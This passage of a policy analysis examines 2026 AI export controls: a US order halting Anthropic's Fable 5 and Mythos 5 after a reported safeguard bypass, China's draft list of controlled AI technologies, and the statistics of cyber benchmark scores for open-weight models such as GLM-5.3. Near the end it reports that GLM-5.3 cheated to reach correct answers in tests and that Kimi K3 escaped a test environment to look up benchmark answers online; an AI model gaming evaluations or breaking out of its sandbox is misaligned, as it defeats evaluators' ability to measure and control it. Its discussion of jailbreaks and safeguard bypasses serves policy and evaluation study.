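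Section 744.22(b) fits the order badly because it concerns a set of named countries, while the order applied to Canadians and Japanese as much as to Russians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity either. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but considers a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

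The 2018 Act has its own procedure for emerging technologies, which includes interagency review and public notice. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed these steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

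Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that is-informed letters usually restrict sales to particular customers. The Anthropic letter instead named two products and covered every foreign buyer, so it was in effect a private control-list entry for those products.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives text, while the model stays on servers Anthropic controls. The order was lawful only if something in that exchange counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possible exports: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

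The weights fit export law most easily because they are a file that someone can copy and send. Ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would have affected mainly foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein notes that these employees might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Some of the models' answers may be controlled technology. The Act's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an unpublished explanation of how to write intrusion software could already fall under entry 4.E.1.c. The customer receives the answer, so there is clearly a transfer. But this theory would justify a licence requirement only for answers of that kind. The letter specified none, and under it a supplier needed a licence even to let a Canadian use Fable 5 for ordinary translation. Mayer Brown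 also points out that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary.

The order therefore depended mainly on the theory that access itself is an export, and BIS had long taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A 2016 BIS rule added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to remote use, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that authority. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, considered the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict access through a chatbot.

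The Harvard essay anticipates that the department will cite distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, access to the hosted model may transfer some of the technology after all. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code but excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a hosted model a controlled release.

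The distillation argument is also not enough to justify the order. Someone might learn something useful about how to build Fable 5 by sending it millions of systematic queries, but not by asking it to correct a letter. A limit on query volume would fit this risk much better than a ban on foreign users.

Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress protects from controls under American sanctions law. The export regulations contain a similar exception for widely disseminated software, which the Harvard essay describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic. However, this defence is hard to combine with the argument that customers never receive the model, because selling them access could then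 hardly have disseminated it.

Under the rules in force in June 2026, the case against treating access as an export seems stronger. In its November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power, BIS took the safer approach of attaching the licence requirement to the chips in the data centre.

### Did the order reduce the risk?

The best argument for the order comes from Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. The company says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and only those safeguards kept these abilities from the general public. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

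When officials learn that researchers have bypassed some of the model's safeguards, they cannot know at first how large the gap is. If it is large, attackers can collect exploits every day the model stays online and keep them after the developer closes the gap. The government, by contrast, can lift a mistaken shutdown after a few weeks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, described the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the problem, and Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

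This argument supports a short pause better than it supports the order's terms. The letter left Americans free to use both models, though an American criminal could exploit the suspected gap just as a foreign one could. The order protected the public from that gap only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones and so blocked everyone.

Anthropic disputed that the gap was serious. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested other models on the findings in the Amazon report. Several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot's open-weight line. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration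 of how to exploit a vulnerability.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the order did little for security because it did not apply to GPT-5.5. The essay cites a British government test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model, however, succeeded more often on the same network.

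Anthropic tested what the bypass exposed, and on that evidence an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that was not available elsewhere. The test does not show that other models match Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, and Anthropic maintains that none does. For judging the order, the test matters more than the comparison with Mythos 5, because the order was a response to the bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it used, so others can repeat much of the work.

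Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts considered the safeguards strong, even though the order treated them as inadequate.

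In an open letter described by Gizmodo, security specialists objected that the shutdown left American defenders unable to use the two models in their work. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, judged that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

### A letter in place of a threshold

Speed was the clearest advantage of the catch-all route. Anthropic received its letter three days after releasing the models, while agreed changes to the computer threshold took seven to eighteen months to become American law. Officials did not have to choose a benchmark, a scaffold or a number of attempts. They could also adjust the restriction as they learned more, first by exempting a list of trusted users and then by withdrawing it. A badly chosen number in a published entry might have stayed in force for years.

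The department gained this speed but left everyone else without a criterion. The four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, several of them about information that a control entry would contain. They asked which capability caused the concern, whether other models had it, including open-weight ones, and whether the department had tested all models by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

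A developer with a similarly capable model could not tell from the letter whether it would face a similar order. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government can now shut down an American model whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases, since all of their safeguards have narrow gaps.

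Other companies had reason to be cautious. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 received its partial exemption. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process. That threat makes the process close to a licensing system, but one with no published standard.

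Because the government kept its criterion secret, it was also impossible to rule out other motives. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. A threshold that applied to every developer would have made it much easier to tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

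Because the letter named products, it applied to every use of Fable 5, including harmless ones, but not to dangerous models from other companies. It also did not define the capability that would bring a successor under control. The partial exemption makes this omission clearer, because neither that decision nor the later release of Fable 5 depended on a change in the underlying model's abilities. The department first released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a list of organisations it trusted. Four days later it released Fable 5 to the public because the safeguards had improved.

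A capability threshold applied to the model alone would have produced the same result on 12 June and 30 June. The drafters of a list entry would therefore have to decide whether a developer should test its model with or without the safeguards, and whether good safeguards or trustworthy customers should justify an exemption.

Two proposals would move from letters towards a published standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS, once it has identified technical parameters for the models that worry it, could publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on the American control list. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

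- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

This scale would at least have given both sides common terms for arguing about the Amazon report. But it measures weaknesses in safeguards, so it doesn't apply to a model that has no safeguards. On its first item, a jailbreak also becomes less severe as other models catch up. That is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but an exporter could not use it as a fixed limit.

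### No operator to write to

Every measure that settled the June dispute required Anthropic to be running the model itself. The company could switch Fable 5 off, limit Mythos 5 to named organisations, add a classifier and watch for new bypasses, using customer data that it keeps for 30 days. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run. It can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one or remove the safeguards from the new one.

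A developer that has already published its model's weights could not comply with a letter sent after release. The government could write to American cloud companies that host the model, but each letter would bind only its recipient, and users with enough hardware could run the model themselves. BIS would also first have to explain why published weights are still subject to its rules despite the public-domain exclusion.

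Before release, though, a letter could stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights without any dispute over hosted access, because weights sent abroad fit export law most easily. But officials would have to know about the model in time and judge it before anyone had reported misuse, since a report like Amazon's would come too late. For open weights, the government therefore needs a test in advance, which a catch-all clause lets it avoid.

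The order may also have made open-weight models more attractive. President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, and President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to such governments as one way to guard against losing access. They add that this protection depends partly on China, which could restrict its companies' future models.

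## China's October 2026 draft list of controlled AI technologies

Four months after the American letter to Anthropic, which contained no threshold, China proposed a control list with dozens of them. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 concern solar panels and five concern biomedicine.

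CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the catalogue's July 2025 edition, describes the catalogue as one of China's three major export control documents, alongside two lists of dual-use items. The catalogue has one part for prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and another for restricted technologies, which exporters can apply for a licence to export. Each entry has a number, the name of a technology and its "control points", which serve the same purpose as the parameters and notes in a Wassenaar entry. The draft adds 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions.

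The public could comment until 15 November, and the announcement sets no date for a final version. All the limits below come from the October draft.

### Three tests for large models

Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, lists many of the draft's numerical limits. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

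- it took at least 10^26 floating-point operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability is at a globally leading level, which means the top ten.

The compute limit is the same as in the repealed American entry 4E091 and has the same strengths and weaknesses. The parameter limit is easier to enforce because inspectors can check it from the weights alone.

The two limits cover different models. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token reaches 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that uses only 50 billion parameters for each token would need more than 300 trillion tokens. Many Chinese developers build sparse models like this, and the parameter limit applies to them long before the compute limit does. But parameters that are inactive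 most of the time add less to a model's ability, and a developer can easily avoid the parameter limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten, so it would meet the ranking test. A developer who keeps a model just below both size limits therefore still needs a licence if the model turns out to be one of the best in the world.

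The draft also controls models by their training data. It would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Chinese law defines both categories by their relevance to national security and the public interest. The controls would apply whatever the model's size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster.

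### A threshold that depends on rivals

Rank is the only parameter in the cases so far that depends on what other companies sell. A model's rank depends on how many models are above it, so its legal status can change even if the model itself does not.

Suppose a Chinese company agrees to install its closed model on a Malaysian bank's servers. The model ranks tenth in the world and is below both size limits, so the company needs a licence only because of the ranking. A week later, an American laboratory releases a better model. The Chinese model falls to eleventh, and the company can deliver it without a licence.

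Conversely, a model can come under control when higher-ranked models are withdrawn. In June, Anthropic shut down its two strongest models because of an American order. If the Chinese rule had been in force then, and the ranking had counted only models that people could use, the shutdown would have brought Chinese models in eleventh and twelfth place under control.

Unlike the computer threshold, a top-ten limit has the advantage of adjusting to the market without revision. It also never covers more than ten models at once, and it takes foreign availability into account, since a buyer who cannot get the tenth-best model may be able to get one of the nine above it.

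A top-ten threshold is much harder to apply than a limit on size. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian says which ranking counts. Public leaderboards use different tests and often disagree about tenth place. Some list the same model several times at different settings, so one company could fill several of the ten places. A ranking by usage would reflect low prices as well as ability. If officials relied on a foreign leaderboard, a private company abroad would in effect decide which Chinese exporters need a licence, and could change which ones do by replacing a test.

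The date on which a model's rank is assessed also matters. If it is the day of export, an exporter cannot be sure when it signs a contract whether it will need a licence to fulfil it. An unreleased model has no public rank, so a company could sell it privately to a foreign customer before anyone had ranked it. A company could also let the leaderboard test only a weaker version.

For cyber risk, the main problem is that rank is relative. The ranking test covers ten models even if none can break into a hospital network, and if twenty can, it misses at least ten of them. A small model trained only for hacking would probably rank low on a general leaderboard, however good it was at attacks. The test identifies technological leaders, which suits a government that wants to keep its best technology at home. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*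 (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who describe this purpose as preventing the outflow of core technologies.

### Performance limits for agents

The entries for agents come closest to a capability evaluation written into law. Rong describes two sets of conditions. An agent technology is restricted if it meets any row of this table:

| Ability | Limits, all of which apply |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks |
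| Cooperation | Runs at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reaches at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

The other set concerns fast decisions in changing situations, and a technology must meet all of its conditions. It must look at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents at once. It must control at least ten units and decide within 200 milliseconds. It must also beat 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark.

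These figures are less exact than a valve's diameter, because a percentage means little without a set of tasks, and Rong's account includes none. Twenty subtasks could mean renaming twenty files or completing twenty stages of an attack on a power company, and an agent that scores 95% on renaming files may score 5% on the attack.

The planning limit is also lower than it seems. If an agent succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time, the subtasks are independent and all of them are necessary, its chance of finishing a chain of 20 is

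0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

An agent exactly at the limit would complete about one chain of subtasks in eight, while an agent with a 99% success rate per subtask would complete 82% of them. The entry treats both agents alike, although only the second could be trusted to work alone for long.

Whether a product exceeds other limits depends on how the buyer sets it up. An exporter could ship an agent that supports 199 tools and leave the customer to add one more. A program's decision time depends partly on the computer it runs on, so the same file could meet the 200-millisecond threshold on a new machine but not on an old one.

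Rong expects the first set of conditions to affect the office and programming agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if these companies transfer them abroad. He associates the second set with military technology, but it may also cover systems that play video games. Programs from NetEase, Tencent and the start-up Inspir.ai have long outperformed 99% of top professionals in games such as *StarCraft II*. These companies could still sell the games, but they might need a licence for the decision engine behind them.

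The draft list also prohibits the export of any agent that reaches the same performance limits and is built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It thus uses performance to identify capable agents and intended use to set how strictly they are controlled, a combination that resembles the American and European rules on intrusion software.

### The two cyber entries

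Two of the AI entries directly concern attacks on computers. One would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutation means rewriting malware so that it works as before but no longer matches the known code patterns that many antivirus programs check for. The other would restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

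The Ministry of Commerce explained the draft in a question-and-answer statement, which Xinhua published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson named both cyber entries but gave no parameter for either, and Rong's account includes none. In the same answer, the spokesperson gave a number for a solar entry, which covers polysilicon technology for production lines of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The spokesperson also said that "most" of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which implies that some do not.

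The ministry has explained the two entries that matter most for cyberattacks only by what the technology does, although the rest of the draft relies heavily on numbers. If the final entries add nothing more specific, they will set no minimum level of capability. A student's script that uses a small language model to rename the variables in an old virus would count as AI-driven mutation of malicious code, and so would a system that can get new malware past a bank's defences. A company that licenses a vulnerability-finding method to a foreign software maker would need permission even if the method rarely finds anything.

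It is harder to tell whether the Chinese entries cover general-purpose models. Wassenaar's entry 4.D.4 requires that software be "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. The names of the Chinese entries contain no such condition, and most strong programming models can write malicious code unless safeguards prevent it. An exporter that reads an American entry too cautiously applies for a licence it does not need, but one that wrongly concludes its technology is prohibited in China gives up the sale, because no licence exists for prohibited technologies.

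The ministry probably does not intend to ban every good programming model. Its spokesperson said the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export, and described the danger as attacks by non-state or malicious groups on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. The wording is also unsettled, since one of the spokesperson's answers refers to "AI-driven" generation of malicious code and another to "autonomously" AI-driven generation. If the second version prevails, a tool that a person directs step by step might fall outside the prohibition.

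The spokesperson also said that the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology. That rule is simple to apply to solar panels, but for these two entries the products would seem to be the finished malware and the discovered vulnerability. Read literally, the draft would prohibit exporting the generator but not its output, much as the Wassenaar entries do.

Still, the ministry sensibly proposed to prohibit the activity that mainly helps attackers and to require a licence for the one that defenders also need. But the spokesperson didn't mention a vulnerability-reporting exemption like the one Wassenaar's members added in 2017, so a Chinese researcher might need a licence to show a foreign manufacturer how an AI tool found a flaw.

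### What counts as an export

The American order in June treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese ministry takes the opposite view. According to its spokesperson, the question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The answers for AI are as follows:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through an API (a connection between programs), an app, a web page or online software | Not an export of model technology |
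| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | Not an export of model technology |
| A company deploys a restricted model locally abroad | Export; needs a licence |
| A company deploys it abroad on its own cloud or in another setting with manageable risk | Export; automatic licence possible |
| A developer releases AI technology as open source | Export; automatic licence |
| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

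Under this rule, a Chinese developer does not have to check its users' nationality, which Anthropic was unable to do in June. But like entry 4E091, the rule does not address misuse of hosted models, and it does not stop foreign competitors from distilling them.

The spokesperson described the exemption for online access only in connection with restricted large models, so it is unclear whether a company may sell foreigners online access to a prohibited malware generator. The exemption for devices is also surprising, since a model that runs on a customer's laptop has usually left the country. That exemption makes sense for a translation app, but a model trained for hacking could also be lightweight.

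The treatment of open-source release shows most clearly what the ministry is trying to protect. A developer needs only an automatic licence to publish a restricted model's weights, and officials would grant it almost as soon as the developer applied. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to sell the unpublished weights of such a model to one bank in Singapore, but only an automatic one to give them to everyone in the world, including criminals. After publication, the controls would no longer apply because the technology would be public.

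This is backwards as a measure against misuse but consistent as industrial policy, because a private sale gives one foreign company an advantage, while open release attracts developers everywhere to Chinese models. The spokesperson said that China wanted to support open-source innovation. An automatic licence would make no sense for a prohibited technology, so a developer presumably could not use open release to get around the ban on malware generators. The spokesperson did not address general models that can also generate malware.

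Even an automatic licence has some value for control because the developer must contact the government before release, when a test could still make a difference. However, the ministry has not announced any capability test for that stage.

### Registration before the list takes effect

Exporters already have a duty to register. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first enter the transaction on a ministry website, including exports already under way. The exporter gives details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Registration applies when:

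- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- the exporter licenses technology from China for use abroad
- the owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity
- the ministry requires registration by notice or in another form.

The last of these gives the ministry a tool like the American is-informed letter. The rule on foreign control fits the case of Manus, which Rong considers an important reason for the new policy. Manus developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The sale would have given an American company control of the technology without anyone needing to send a file to a foreign customer. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it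 was independent again.

By 23 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. If so, the interim system did not delay these two leading developers for long. The system gives the ministry a record of who exports which AI technologies. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their products fall under the descriptions.

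### Precision and dynamic adjustment

The ministry defends the draft as precise and limited. Its spokesperson argued that technical indicators give companies a clear boundary, and promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. Officials first consulted research institutes, industry associations and major companies. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the Beijing firm Dacheng, told Yuyuan Tantian that the control points for some AI entries changed repeatedly over several months to keep up with the industry. They said companies now want clearer guidance on how to apply the control points.

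Yuyuan Tantian adds that with objective numbers, companies don't have to guess what officials want, and officials can concentrate on real risks. The commentary contrasts this with American rules that treat countries differently, but the contrast is overstated because the ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The same commentary argues more convincingly that testing a model for danger costs far less than training one, so many institutes and governments can check each other's results. That would support a capability threshold for cyberattacks. The three tests for large models do not use such a threshold, because compute and parameter counts measure size, and a rank measures market position.

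Observers outside the ministry doubt that the revision is as routine as officials say. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's competition with Washington. Rong calls it the start of a stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first, and regards the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. Rong also considers the chip-design limits fairly low, so that they cover nearly all of China's leading chip designers.

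The promise of dynamic adjustment supports the same conclusion. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies once they were no longer advanced. This is reasonable for solar cells, because an old method gives a foreign competitor little advantage. But malware from an old generator can still shut down a hospital that has not updated its computers, even when better generators are available everywhere.

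## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber scores of open-weight models

The Chinese ministry has published no threshold for either cyber entry in its draft. To add one, officials would have to score real models, and two Chinese releases illustrate the difficulties. Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Both are open-weight models with considerable skill at attacking software. Several outside testers have published scores for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot has published its own scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

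### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to online users on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the model's cyber skills advanced faster than Z.ai expected during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

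CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It ranked the model first for cyber capability among the open-weight models it had evaluated and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI bases such comparisons on a combined score from several benchmarks. Its similar report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 explains that 400 more points on this scale mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A gain of 400 points would therefore take a model from solving one task in eleven (odds of 1 to 10) to one in two (even odds). CAISI measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since the trend line for leading American models passed that model's score.

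Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself, roughly four months before mid-August. Anthropic compared the two models directly on ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. Its tasks use flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic values the benchmark because it tests whether a model can write a complete exploit, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could show that a flaw exists.

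GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. On a separate 100-task test, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program's control flow in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. An attacker who hijacks the control flow decides which instructions the program runs next.

### A threshold of 13%

Suppose a control entry covered any model that completes at least 13% of ExploitBench attempts. Mythos Preview, with 13.7%, would need a licence, and GLM-5.3, with 12.2%, would not. The difference is 1.5 percentage points. If all attempts are independent, its standard error is

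√(0.122 × 0.878/410 + 0.137 × 0.863/410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −3 to +6 points. It includes zero, so chance alone could explain why one model scored above the threshold and the other below it.

A repeat of the test could easily give a different legal result. If the models' true success rates are the ones Anthropic observed, GLM-5.3 would reach the 13% threshold in about 30% of repeats, and Mythos Preview would fall below it in about 36%. Both models would keep their original classifications in the same repeat less than half the time.

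The models may still differ. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result reasonably, but at the top of the interval, Mythos Preview would succeed about 50% more often than GLM-5.3. A laboratory would need about 8,200 attempts per model, twenty times as many as Anthropic made, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points. The 100-task test is also inconclusive, because the interval for the two-point difference runs from about −4 to +8 if each model tried each task once.

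Repeated attempts at the same tasks add more uncertainty. CAISI counts 41 tasks in ExploitBench, so 410 attempts probably means ten at each. A model that fails on a flaw once will often fail on it again, so ten attempts at one flaw reveal less than one attempt at each of ten flaws. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how closely results on the same task agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for completely. With ten attempts and a *ρ* of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the variance is 5.5 times as large and the interval 2.3 times as wide. GLM-5.3's own success rate could then be anywhere from about 5% to 20%.

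This wider range matters if officials want to know how well a model exploits browser flaws in general. If the law named these 41 tasks as the test, the choice of tasks would add no uncertainty, and officials could measure the score as precisely as they wanted by running more attempts. But the score would measure performance on only 41 known flaws, and a developer could make sure its model did badly on them.

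### One benchmark, two scores

Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is 54.4%, more than four times Anthropic's figure. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives that score along with Z.ai's results on CyberGym, which tests how well models detect vulnerabilities. Three possible thresholds would classify the models in three different ways:

| Hypothetical threshold | GLM-5.3 | Claude model | Needs a licence |
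|---|---|---|---|
| 13% on ExploitBench, Anthropic's figures | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% | Only the Claude model |
| 50% on ExploitBench, Z.ai's figures | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | Both |
| 84% on CyberGym, Z.ai's figures | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% | Only GLM-5.3 |

The two ExploitBench figures probably differ mostly because Anthropic and Z.ai count success differently. CAISI describes the benchmark as measuring progress along an "exploitation ladder", and a model may climb part of it without completing an exploit. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% in the joint British and American government test without ever achieving full code execution, according to TechInformed. Anthropic's 50 successes are complete exploits, while Z.ai's percentage seems to include partial progress. Differences in scaffold and budget may also explain some of the gap. An entry that simply set a limit of "50% on ExploitBench"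 would leave exporters to choose between the two ways of counting.

The CyberGym row shows that a single cyber score also depends on how it weights different skills. Mythos 5, which the American government restricted in June, scores slightly lower than GLM-5.3 at detecting vulnerabilities but far higher at exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills, or only the second if the vulnerability is already published. The weight given to each skill can decide which model gets the higher overall score.

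Longer attacks need further skills, such as moving from one machine to the next. Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. With only 13 scenarios, the 95% interval for the share it can complete runs from about 5% to 54%. Counting a scenario as complete after one success also favours a model that gets more attempts.

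Some apparent successes come from cheating rather than from attacking the target. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how the model reached some of its answers this way in Irregular's tests. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online. A script that checks only the final answer would count such a result as a successful attack, so a regulator would need people or other software to examine how the model reached its answers. The regulator would also have to decide how to score a model that broke into the testing system instead of the target, since that model failed the assigned task but showed some skill at breaking into computers.

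### Months behind the frontier

Officials might avoid choosing a benchmark by controlling every model within a certain number of months of the frontier, but estimates of the lag also differ. CAISI puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate cyber index from the research group Epoch AI and puts the lag at six to seven months. If an entry covered models less than five months behind, GLM-5.3 would need a licence on CAISI's estimate but not on Epoch's.

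The lag changes over time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for leading open models through most of 2025. If officials measured the lag on the day of export, a model's legal status could also change as it aged. GLM-5.3, about four months behind in mid-August by CAISI's estimate, would have passed a five-month limit by mid-September and needed no licence, although it was exactly as dangerous as before. Like China's top-ten test, a lag measures a model's position relative to its competitors rather than the harm it could do.

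### The score without safeguards

The June order left open whether a regulator should test a model with its safeguards on or off. The case for testing with them off is clearer for open-weight models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but acknowledged that these protections are harder to enforce after release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing exploits. CAISI also pointed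 out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

A regulator should therefore score an open-weight model with its safeguards off, but officials still cannot tell from the score how much harm will follow. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. The evidence is fairly weak, because the weights had been public for less than six weeks and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to find and repair flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and no benchmark accounts for that benefit.

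### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

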